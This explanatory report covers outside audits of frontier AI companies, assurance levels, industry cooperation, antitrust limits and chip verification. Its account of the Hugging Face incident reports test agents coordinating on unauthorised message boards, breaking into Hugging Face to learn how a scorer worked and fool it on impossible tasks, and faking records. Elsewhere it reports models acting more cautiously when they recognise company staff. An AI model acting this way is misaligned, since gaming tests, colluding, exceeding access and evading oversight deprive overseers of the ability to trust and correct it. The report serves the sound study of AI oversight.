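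Both sides also have secrets to protect: the company has its parameters and training methods, and the auditor has test questions that lose their value if the company trains a model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect these secrets poorly, especially the evaluator's. Some solutions are simple, such as having auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices. Others use sealed computing environments in which neither party can see what the other has put in. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Google DeepMind announced its own pilot in August 2026, described in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). Secrecy is a good reason to control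 access carefully but a weaker reason to refuse it, because companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems.

Auditors then rerun some of the company's tests and add their own, ideally after writing down what would count as a pass. They also check that the model they tested is the one customers use. The Frontier Model Forum similarly distinguishes between confirming that a developer's assessment was sound and applying independent methods.

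Tests are the weakest part of an audit, because a model may behave differently in front of an auditor than it does elsewhere. In August, the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who they believe they are talking to, Krywko writes. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer ones do not, which makes the effect harder to spot. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it does not think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that this would not help anyone anticipate new problems. Records and interviews are much less affected, because they can show whether managers ignored a failed test, however the model behaves.

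Before the auditor publishes its report, the company can correct factual errors and respond to the findings, and the auditor records any objections. In the report, the auditor states what it examined and left out, its conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and how much confidence readers should have in them. The board and executives see the full version, and some regulators may too. The public gets a summary or a version with sensitive details removed.

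An audit's conclusions can go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing things that change slowly, such as safety culture, once or twice a year, with extra reviews after a major training run, release or incident. Automated monitoring would track faster changes in how systems behave. A certificate would become invalid after an important change, though the industry has not agreed on how large that change would have to be.

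### Four levels of assurance

The paper's AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The last column gives the paper's January 2026 estimate of when each level would be feasible.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1:** limited assurance | Typically a few weeks to a small number of months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, and limited internal information about it | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps between policies and documents, basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems or training, any intentional concealment | Now |
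| **AAL-2:** moderate assurance | At least months | Gray-box access to key systems, samples of logs, compute records, safety documents, interviews across the company | Negligence, gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined, cherry-picked test results, basic security failures | Problems in areas not sampled, long-running concealment, undisclosed training, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
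| **AAL-3:** high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any system, process or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting, undisclosed major training runs, material misrepresentation | Extremely sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties, compromised hardware supply chains | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
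| **AAL-4:** very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, full access for several independently selected teams, short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including relatively small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade checks, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier. METR, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI models, carried out what they consider one of the first AAL-1 audits when it reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk.

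An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-4, auditors could determine whether a company had kept to an agreement, even if it had tried to cheat. The paper calls this "treaty-grade" confirmation, which could be used, for example, to check an agreement between the United States and China.

The audit level a slowdown needs depends on how much the companies distrust each other. In the stag hunt described earlier, an AAL-2 audit might be enough to show that a competitor is serious about slowing down. In the prisoner's dilemma, companies have a motive to deceive auditors in ways that AAL-1 and AAL-2 auditors assume they do not. According to the paper, even AAL-3 would not satisfy a very sceptical competitor when the stakes are very high.

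Brundage's nuclear inspector, who returns often and can look at anything, most resembles an AAL-3 auditor. His January paper described that level as at least very difficult, so a company that accepted his proposal in August probably could not have arranged such an audit immediately. It would have had to start with a shallower audit and pay to develop the methods for a deeper one.

The main obstacle is a shortage of experts, not money. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. These are small sums compared with the billions a company can spend on developing one model. Experts are harder to find, and Chiodo thinks an audit team needs one for every role in the development team, because nobody else can properly check the work done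 in that role. Brundage and colleagues would let a lead auditor hire specialists from several organisations, which would spread the available experts further but would not increase their number.

### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident

The most detailed public example of outside access in 2026 is the investigation that followed the Hugging Face break-in. METR had called for independent investigations of the root causes of such incidents, The Decoder reported. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to admit Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, took no payment and published their report on 26 August. OpenAI also hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings in its own account, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

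The agreement covered seven questions. The investigators could ask which models had taken part, what instructions they had received, what they had done and how they had reasoned, and whether they had hidden their actions or worked together. OpenAI added a question about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

Wijk and colleagues received about 1.2 million entries from the message board that the agents had set up, and roughly 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work with their unedited reasoning. They also talked in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. This access was unusually generous, but OpenAI granted it in stages. The company had planned a two-day visit and at first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It invited the investigators back twice after they found gaps in the data, and they substantially revised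 their report each time. A single visit would have produced a less complete and less reliable account, which supports Brundage's insistence on frequent access.

The results went well beyond confirming OpenAI's account. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and roughly 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were more interested in learning how the automated scorer worked than in getting the answers to their test, because they wanted to trick the scorer into passing them on impossible tasks. Protecting the answers better would therefore not remove the motive for another attack.

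There was also a lot that the investigators could not examine:

- They could not run the prototype that made up about 95 percent of the agents, which OpenAI had already shut down.
- They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request data from it.
- The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of the company's own investigation and its plans to fix the problems.
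- It also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI had disclosed that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training as early as May.

These exclusions removed most of the questions that would have made the investigation an audit. Taylor notes, for instance, that OpenAI didn't connect the intrusion to its own tests until five days after Hugging Face had contained it. An auditor would want to know why OpenAI took so long.

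OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. To guard against misuse of this power, the investigators had negotiated a statement at the top of the report on whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an explanation in the text. They reported no such removals. The text does mention one explained removal: OpenAI took out some details about how the prototype was trained and used.

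The investigators also had more data than any human could read in six days, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits. About 5 percent of the agents in the incident had run on the same model. Wijk and colleagues caught it making errors and uncritically adopting the perspective of the agents it was studying, and could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. At least 96 of the transcripts also contained records that the agents had faked. The cases the investigators found were obvious, small-scale experiments, but they may have missed subtler ones. Future auditors will face the same choice between reading only a tiny sample themselves and trusting an AI system to read the rest.

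The investigation does not exactly match any assurance level. The investigators saw the models' raw reasoning, but they spent less time than a typical AAL-1 audit takes and did not assess the company's practices. The investigation still showed that a frontier AI company can give outsiders access to very sensitive records within weeks of a serious failure, and that outsiders can learn something from the records.

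### What companies promised and what followed

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to improve AI more slowly. He proposed that companies have outside evaluators work inside them on a continuing basis, where they could check whether a slowdown was real. Krywko reports that Anthropic would give these evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Sam Altman made a similar commitment for OpenAI the same day.

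Amodei reserved the right to remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but said Anthropic could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, still expects decisions about removals to be political and commercial. The kind of statement that METR and Redwood negotiated offers some protection, because readers at least learn when something important is missing.

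Edwards and Chiodo also worry that auditors who share an office and go for drinks with a company's staff will find it hard to criticise them. This is a real danger, but auditors who keep their distance learn less about how a company works. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports similar doubts about the independence of AI evaluation and the state of its science.

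Evaluators soon set out their own terms in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories. The signatories welcomed the companies' calls and cited posts by Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. They wanted each company to admit several evaluation organisations, let them disagree in public and leave them full control over what they write. They also said frontier AI companies should not own or govern these organisations, have other significant business with them or pay them according to their findings.

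Within three weeks, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of what employees may tell such outsiders. The company had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal story of 1 October summarised in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). A week later the three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, replied in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

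All three had worked on issues related to Brundage's proposals. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. According to the letter, she also coined the term "pacing".

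They denied any misconduct. They wrote that Korbak had tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing during an unprecedented investigation, and that Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had already asked the company to remove her access to an executive's inbox when she accidentally opened a sensitive email there, they said, and she reported it within minutes. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to stop making its models harder to monitor, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

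OpenAI denied that it had dismissed the researchers for raising safety concerns and called their conduct a "significant breach of trust", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026) reports that the company said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies.

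The two sides disagree most directly about whether the rules were clear, and their public statements do not settle it. A company that cannot punish leaks will not trust an auditor with its secrets. But auditors need employees to talk to them, and after three sudden dismissals some employees may say less than the rules allow. Written rules on what staff may tell an auditor would help with both problems, whichever side is right.

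Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR. Instead, OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors but thought the arrangement fell short of the access Altman had promised in September. OpenAI presented it as fulfilling a different commitment, under the White House Accord, and did not mention Altman's pledge. It also described the agreements as a first phase, so it may still intend to go further.

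### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard show what can go wrong when auditors earn most of their money from a few large clients. In most industries the audited company chooses its auditor, who may go easy on it to be hired again. A rule that payment must not depend on the findings does not remove that incentive. Even an unpaid evaluator, as METR was at OpenAI, has a similar incentive because the company still decides whether to invite it back.

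Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between audit work and jobs at the companies they audit, in either direction. They say lead auditors should not own shares in a company they audit. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. The paper also proposes an organisation to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditors after Enron.

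Some of these rules are hard to apply in such a small industry. Financial auditing standards treat a client as a possible threat to independence when it provides more than about 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. An AI auditor with no other business would need at least seven equally large clients to get below 15 percent from each, and there may not be seven companies at the frontier. Long waiting periods also exclude many of the people who know how these companies work. The paper suggests that recent employees could advise on narrow technical questions without leading an audit. The field is so small that the paper's own contributors include staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which already assess frontier models.

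The rules evaluators have written for themselves have gaps. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, bans payments that depend on results and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting work and pending job offers, and that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He gives a hypothetical example in which a brother and sister found an AI company together. The brother gives her his shares, leaves and sets up an evaluation organisation with money from their father, an investor in the company. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary.

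The case is exaggerated, but milder versions of these ties are likely in a field this small. Stricter disclosure could deal with most of them. Bak-Coleman's point about future access is harder to answer, since disclosure can't stop an evaluator from worrying about being invited back. The best remedy is to take the choice of auditor away from the company. For example, all the companies could pay into a common fund that an independent body uses to appoint auditors and replace them regularly. Companies could set this up voluntarily, but any of them could leave, so a legal requirement would be more dependable.

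### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Like Brundage, David Robinson is a former OpenAI employee who looks to nuclear power for a standard. Robinson, who had led transparency work on the company's safety team, left in the autumn and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". He considered failures inevitable under that approach and argued that the stakes grow as AI becomes more capable. As an example, he cited OpenAI's failure to stop its models from going rogue during testing.

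Robinson's argument is about the level of caution, while Brundage's comparison is about access, and both are useful. Nuclear engineers treat safety as a property of the whole plant, including its staff and management, and regard a near miss as a warning that a worse accident could follow. An AI company that did the same would treat an escaped test model as a reason to examine its entire testing operation. The US nuclear regulator has also long stationed its own inspectors at plants, and it limits how long they can stay at one site so that they do not grow too close to the staff they work among every day.

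The comparison with nuclear inspection is weaker when it comes to what an inspector would check. Reactors change slowly and engineers know a lot about how they can fail, so inspectors can check them against detailed standards. AI companies change their systems all the time, and Brundage and colleagues concede that there are not yet agreed criteria detailed enough for auditing them. Even with a nuclear inspector's access, an AI auditor would often have to decide what counts as safe enough, as well as whether the company had met that standard.

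Brundage also wants audits to reassure competitors that a company is keeping an agreement. This is less like safety inspection than like the work of the international inspectors who check that countries are not secretly diverting nuclear material to weapons, and who have to assume that their hosts might lie. At AAL-4, the paper adds checks on the chips to interviews and documents, because a determined cheat could falsify everything else.

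The largest difference is in authority. A nuclear regulator can order an unsafe reactor to shut down, but when an AI auditor invited by a company reports a serious fault, the company decides what to do about it unless a law or contract gives the finding some force.

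## Cooperation between competing companies

Brundage's second proposal is that AI companies take an active part in existing bodies where they can meet, such as the Frontier Model Forum, and create new ones. Companies need these meetings to agree beforehand what each would do about a bad audit result, and such agreements would give auditors' findings more weight.

Brundage's example is Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, also known as SpaceXAI. According to PRIME's summary, Brundage notes that Musk had recently called for AI companies to meet regularly and compare notes on safety, as though the idea were new. Brundage adds that Musk or his staff could join such discussions immediately if SpaceX joined the Forum.

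### Musk's call for safety meetings

In an interview that The Economist published on 23 July 2026, Musk said he wanted the leading companies to hold a call every few weeks about safety and security, starting immediately, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. He also wanted competitors to have a week or two with each new model before its release, so that they could "keep each other honest". The government would step in only if a company was not working to fix a flagged problem. Musk recorded the interview the day before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, so he was not responding to that news.

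Brundage was right that SpaceX had stayed out of the Forum. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, published in August, lists the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and notes that SpaceXAI is not among them. There is no sign that it has joined since. Musk's company did make a different joint commitment in late September, when xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on audits and board oversight along with Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

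"Tomorrow" slightly exaggerates how soon xAI could join the Frontier Model Forum, because the Forum chooses its members. The Forum's *Membership* lists three criteria: evidence that a firm can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, a proven commitment to safety and security, and a willingness to contribute to the Forum's work. xAI should easily meet the first, but the existing members might disagree about whether it meets the second.

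Membership would also give Musk only part of what he asked for, since Forum members do not show each other their unreleased models. In September he repeated and widened the request, asking that three or four Chinese companies take part alongside the main American ones and that all of them let competitors test their models before release (Rubio-Licht 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Competitors have the skill to find faults and a strong incentive to look for them. But they would also learn how good each other's next AI models were, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, that kind of knowledge can increase the danger.

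### What the Frontier Model Forum can do

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported nonprofit founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum's *Advancing frontier AI safety and security* describes its main tasks as identifying best practices, supporting the development of standards, advancing research and helping members and others share information. Its work covers biological, cyber and nuclear risks, the security of AI systems, and the frameworks in which companies set out how they will handle dangerous abilities. It also runs a fund for safety research, which announced new grants in December 2025. In February 2026, the Forum published a progress report on information sharing.

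The Forum's members share information about threats and vulnerabilities voluntarily. If one company discovers a trick that gets past its safeguards, for example, it could warn the others before criminals try the same trick on their models. The Forum can also recommend good practices, but it cannot make members follow them, and it has no authority over companies outside it. Any slowdown its members agreed on would leave out SpaceX, every start-up and every Chinese developer.

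Even among its members, the Forum has not managed to organise cooperation that would clearly benefit them all. *Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each accused Chinese companies of doing this to their models on an industrial scale. Each company sees only the suspicious accounts on its own service, so the evidence is scattered. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that US models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped cut that lead to between four and six months. Yet the members had been very cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security reports that Meserole gave antitrust law as the reason.

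Companies that want to avoid a slowdown might well use antitrust law as an excuse not to cooperate. They have no such motive with distillation, because stopping it would protect their own sales, but they still held back, which suggests that the law is a real obstacle. However, the evidence comes from interested parties. Meserole speaks for the companies, and the institute behind the Just Security article helped shape a bill to change the law. The article also acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may limit cooperation. Musk and Sam Altman, for instance, were fighting in court and on social media that summer, although Musk said they could set their differences aside.

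### The proposed standards authority

A more ambitious body was already under discussion when Brundage wrote. On 14 July, a week before OpenAI's disclosure, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published an essay proposing a US-led standards body for frontier AI. He wanted to model it on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, rather than create a new federal agency, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Hassabis argued that rapid progress required a "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous" way of testing models. CNN reported in September that the essay had led to talks between Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which were under way before Dario Amodei called for a slowdown.

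FINRA is a private nonprofit that regulates brokers, the firms that buy and sell shares and other securities for customers. It writes rules for them, inspects their books and can fine them or bar them from the business. Its members fund it, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of its rules and can overturn its penalties. FINRA's rules have force because US law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to belong, so a broker that FINRA expels loses its livelihood.

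On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead with the group without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by early 2027 and planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

| | FINRA | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as planned in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must belong** | Nearly every US broker that deals with the public | Undecided |
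| **Who writes the rules** | FINRA, with the SEC's approval | The authority |
| **Who enforces them** | FINRA, through inspections, fines and bans | Not set out |
| **Who supervises it** | The SEC | No government body |

The fullest account of the plan is Li's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn that draws on The Information's report. The authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents and set qualifications for auditors. It would also turn the companies' voluntary promises into specific practices. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this, but some in the group thought it lacked the resources to keep up.

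These functions would help because auditors still lack detailed criteria, and two companies can describe similar incidents so differently that outsiders struggle to compare them. A common standard would also let a company show that it was keeping the same promise as its competitors.

The plan leaves out the part of FINRA that makes companies obey. An AI company that broke the authority's rules could leave and keep selling its models, unless customers or insurers insisted on certification. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone cannot change companies' behaviour. Someone must also be able to require a company to fix what the testers find, and there must be a way to tell the people affected about a failed check.

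The three companies originally wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed it, according to Li, and the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

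In the same account, someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum warned that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation, which may solve nothing. This is a fair objection to the second half of Brundage's proposal. The Forum already supports work on standards, so a new body is worth creating only if it can do things the Forum can't, such as test a model against its developer's wishes or publish the result when a model fails a test.

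### Why a joint delay is legally riskier than a warning

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices, as illegal *per se*, regardless of any justification. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, examining the harm to competition and any benefits.

Safety is a poor defence under either approach. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose ethics code forbade members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court replied that Congress had already chosen competition, and judges could not excuse an agreement on the ground that competition itself was harmful. An AI company that defended a joint slowdown by saying the race was dangerous would be making much the same argument.

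The antitrust risk depends on what the companies do together. If Anthropic warns OpenAI about a new way to steal a model, customers of both companies lose nothing. According to Just Security, at least some sharing of this kind is already legal. The risk is that engineers might also discuss release plans. A company that learns its competitor will release nothing before March has less reason to hurry, and a court could see regular exchanges about future products as a way of coordinating them.

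Agreeing on a standard goes further because it limits how companies compete. If every member must test a model for a month before release, no member can win customers by releasing it after a week. Companies in many industries set standards legally, and some of these standards make products better or easier to compare. But established companies can also write requirements that only they can afford to meet. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), an anonymous antitrust expert pointed to a long history of industries adopting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

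An agreement to delay products makes customers wait for models that competition would have brought them sooner. Lawyers call this an output restraint, and Just Security warns that courts might treat it as illegal *per se*. Even a modest agreement could carry this risk. The June executive order asked companies to give the government 30 days with a new model before release. Several companies might be willing to allow 90 days, but none wants to be the only one to lose the two extra months. If they all agreed to wait, they would be jointly delaying their products. The legal risk is therefore highest for the kind of cooperation that a slowdown requires.

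Companies find it hard to learn how much cooperation antitrust law allows. The Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024. Either agency can give an opinion on a particular plan, but this often takes months. That is too slow for a researcher who finds a flaw and needs to warn another company, and cautious company lawyers tend to forbid such warnings.

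### The lawsuit over the alleged slowdown

In an essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of AI progress (Cheng, 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*). Altman, Musk and Hassabis replied favourably in public the same day. The first legal challenge came on 18 September, when four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California.

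They claim that this exchange amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. A plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can collect three times the loss, so even a small loss per person could add up to a very large sum. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs trace the coordination to the July letter, in which employees described the pressure not to slow down alone.

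The plaintiffs would have to prove that the companies reached an agreement. Four executives publicly praising the same idea is weak evidence of one, especially since none of them named a model his company would hold back. Still, the lawsuit gives the companies' lawyers a reason to advise against further meetings.

The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own for the sake of safety, and object only to companies agreeing to do so. The companies say competition makes it impossible to slow down alone, yet antitrust law, as the plaintiffs read it, forbids the joint restraint that would remove this difficulty. The plaintiffs also don't object to companies asking for regulation. A law that set the pace for everyone would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies don't make an agreement with each other by obeying the same rule.

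### Requests for an exemption

In his essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law to begin giving the public confidence in its safety. They were partly talking about different things, since a company can admit auditors or publish its test methods without asking its competitors, but agreeing with them to limit progress carries the legal risk.

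The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller takes a view closer to Altman's in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, arguing that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also opposed a formal exemption, although several wanted the agencies to publish guidance or respond quickly to companies' questions. One feared that technology would soon make legislation obsolete, and preferred guidance because the agencies could change or withdraw it more easily.

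Guidance tells companies what federal agencies intend to do, but it does not bind private plaintiffs like the four subscribers who sued in September. The United States has dealt with this problem before. In April 2014 the DOJ and the FTC stated that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Companies remained uncertain, so in December 2015 Congress passed a law that explicitly protected such sharing.

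Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two members of the House introduced a similar bill for AI on 23 July 2026. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would protect companies that share information or help each other to reduce certain serious risks. These include AI-assisted weapons, theft of models by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, and a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee an AI system or switch it off. The bill also covers AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of the other risks, so a joint delay in automated AI research could qualify.

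Companies would have to notify the DOJ before they delayed anything together. If someone sued them, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to reduce a listed risk. The DOJ could also ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to make the risk worse. The single-purpose requirement may be the hardest to satisfy, since a slowdown would also save the companies some of the cost of racing each other, and a plaintiff would surely argue that this was the real reason. The bill would remove one reason not to make such agreements, but it would not force companies to keep them.

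Congress had considered such protection before the September argument. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill.

The administration was hostile to the companies' request. On 15 September FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion, and noted that President Trump would set the government's AI policy. In October the administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the request as one for a broad exemption, which would go well beyond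 the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

### Whether cooperation would become a cartel

Some suspect that leading AI companies would use safety to protect their position, either by agreeing not to compete too hard or by writing rules that smaller companies can't meet. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but they also propose a way to structure safety talks until the US government provides better leadership.

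Other critics doubt that the companies intend to slow down. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, describes Amodei's proposals as relatively toothless and sees no substantive sign that Anthropic is holding back its models. This complaint is hard to reconcile with the subscribers' lawsuit, because customers can have lost something only if the promises to slow down have already had some effect.

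The cartel charge is more convincing against rules that bind the whole industry than against a slowdown by the leaders alone. If only the three leading companies slowed down, they would save money by not racing each other, but every company behind them, including Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers, would have time to catch up. The leaders would gain much more from rules that also bound those companies, particularly if the rules required expensive tests that a large company could easily pay for.

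The proposed standards authority may or may not harm competition. Meta and many developers of open-weight models will probably not face its first evaluations, so it would not hold them back at the start. But the authority would decide which models are capable enough to need evaluation. A smaller developer that reached the threshold later could have to follow standards written by its three largest competitors, and some people in the industry already fear that smaller developers would have little say in them. FINRA raises a similar concern, but the SEC can refuse a FINRA rule that harms competition, and the companies' plan gives nobody that power over the authority.

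Companies could reduce much of the suspicion without waiting for Congress. They could publish the agenda and results of their meetings, let smaller developers and outside experts help write the standards, and keep product plans and release dates out of the discussion. They could also scale the cost of testing to a model's abilities, so that a start-up with a modest model would not have to pay for the tests a frontier system needs. These steps would make it harder for a company to pass off a commercial agreement as a safety measure, though they would not make a joint delay legal.

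## Checking what AI chips are used for

Even a legal agreement to slow down would need a way to check that every company was keeping it. Auditors can read documents and question staff, but a company that meant to cheat would keep a secret training run out of its documents and hide it from most of its staff. The run would still need a lot of chips and electricity. Brundage's third proposal is that AI companies invest in technology for checking how they use their chips. According to PRIME, he has in mind tools that could prove that chips are only running existing AI systems and not training new ones, that the chips are in a particular place, and that the system a company tested is the one it has deployed at scale.

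Brundage has worked on this problem for years. He was the lead author of a paper published in spring 2020, a month before the language model GPT-3 came out. He and his co-authors, from OpenAI, Google, several universities and think tanks, wanted experts in computer security, hardware and cryptography to help make claims about AI development provable. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post by Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification hardware, traces the field to that paper.

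### Whether chips are training new models

Training and inference can run on the same chips but use them differently. During inference, a model produces its answer one small piece at a time. During training, the chips work through a batch of examples, adjust the model's parameters and start on the next batch. A large training run repeats this cycle many thousands of times on thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results. The cycle leaves traces in the chips' activity, their power use and the traffic between them.

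The first detailed plan for using such traces was *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a DeepMind language model. Shavit proposed that a chip's firmware, its built-in software, should log limited information about what the chip was doing. Other hardware features would prove that the owner had not replaced the firmware. Inspectors would collect logs from a sample of chips and work out whether the owner had done a forbidden training run in the past few months. A small sample can be enough because a large run uses so many chips. If a run used a tenth of a company's chips, a random sample of 29 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them.

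Shavit wanted the system to withstand hackers working for a state without forcing companies to disclose their training data. Countries that make chips would also track every one, so that nobody could secretly stockpile them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) develops the idea of having the chips themselves provide evidence. A chip would issue signed certificates stating, for instance, how large a job was or how many hours the chip had been active. Regulators could add up the certificates to see whether a training run had crossed a legal limit.

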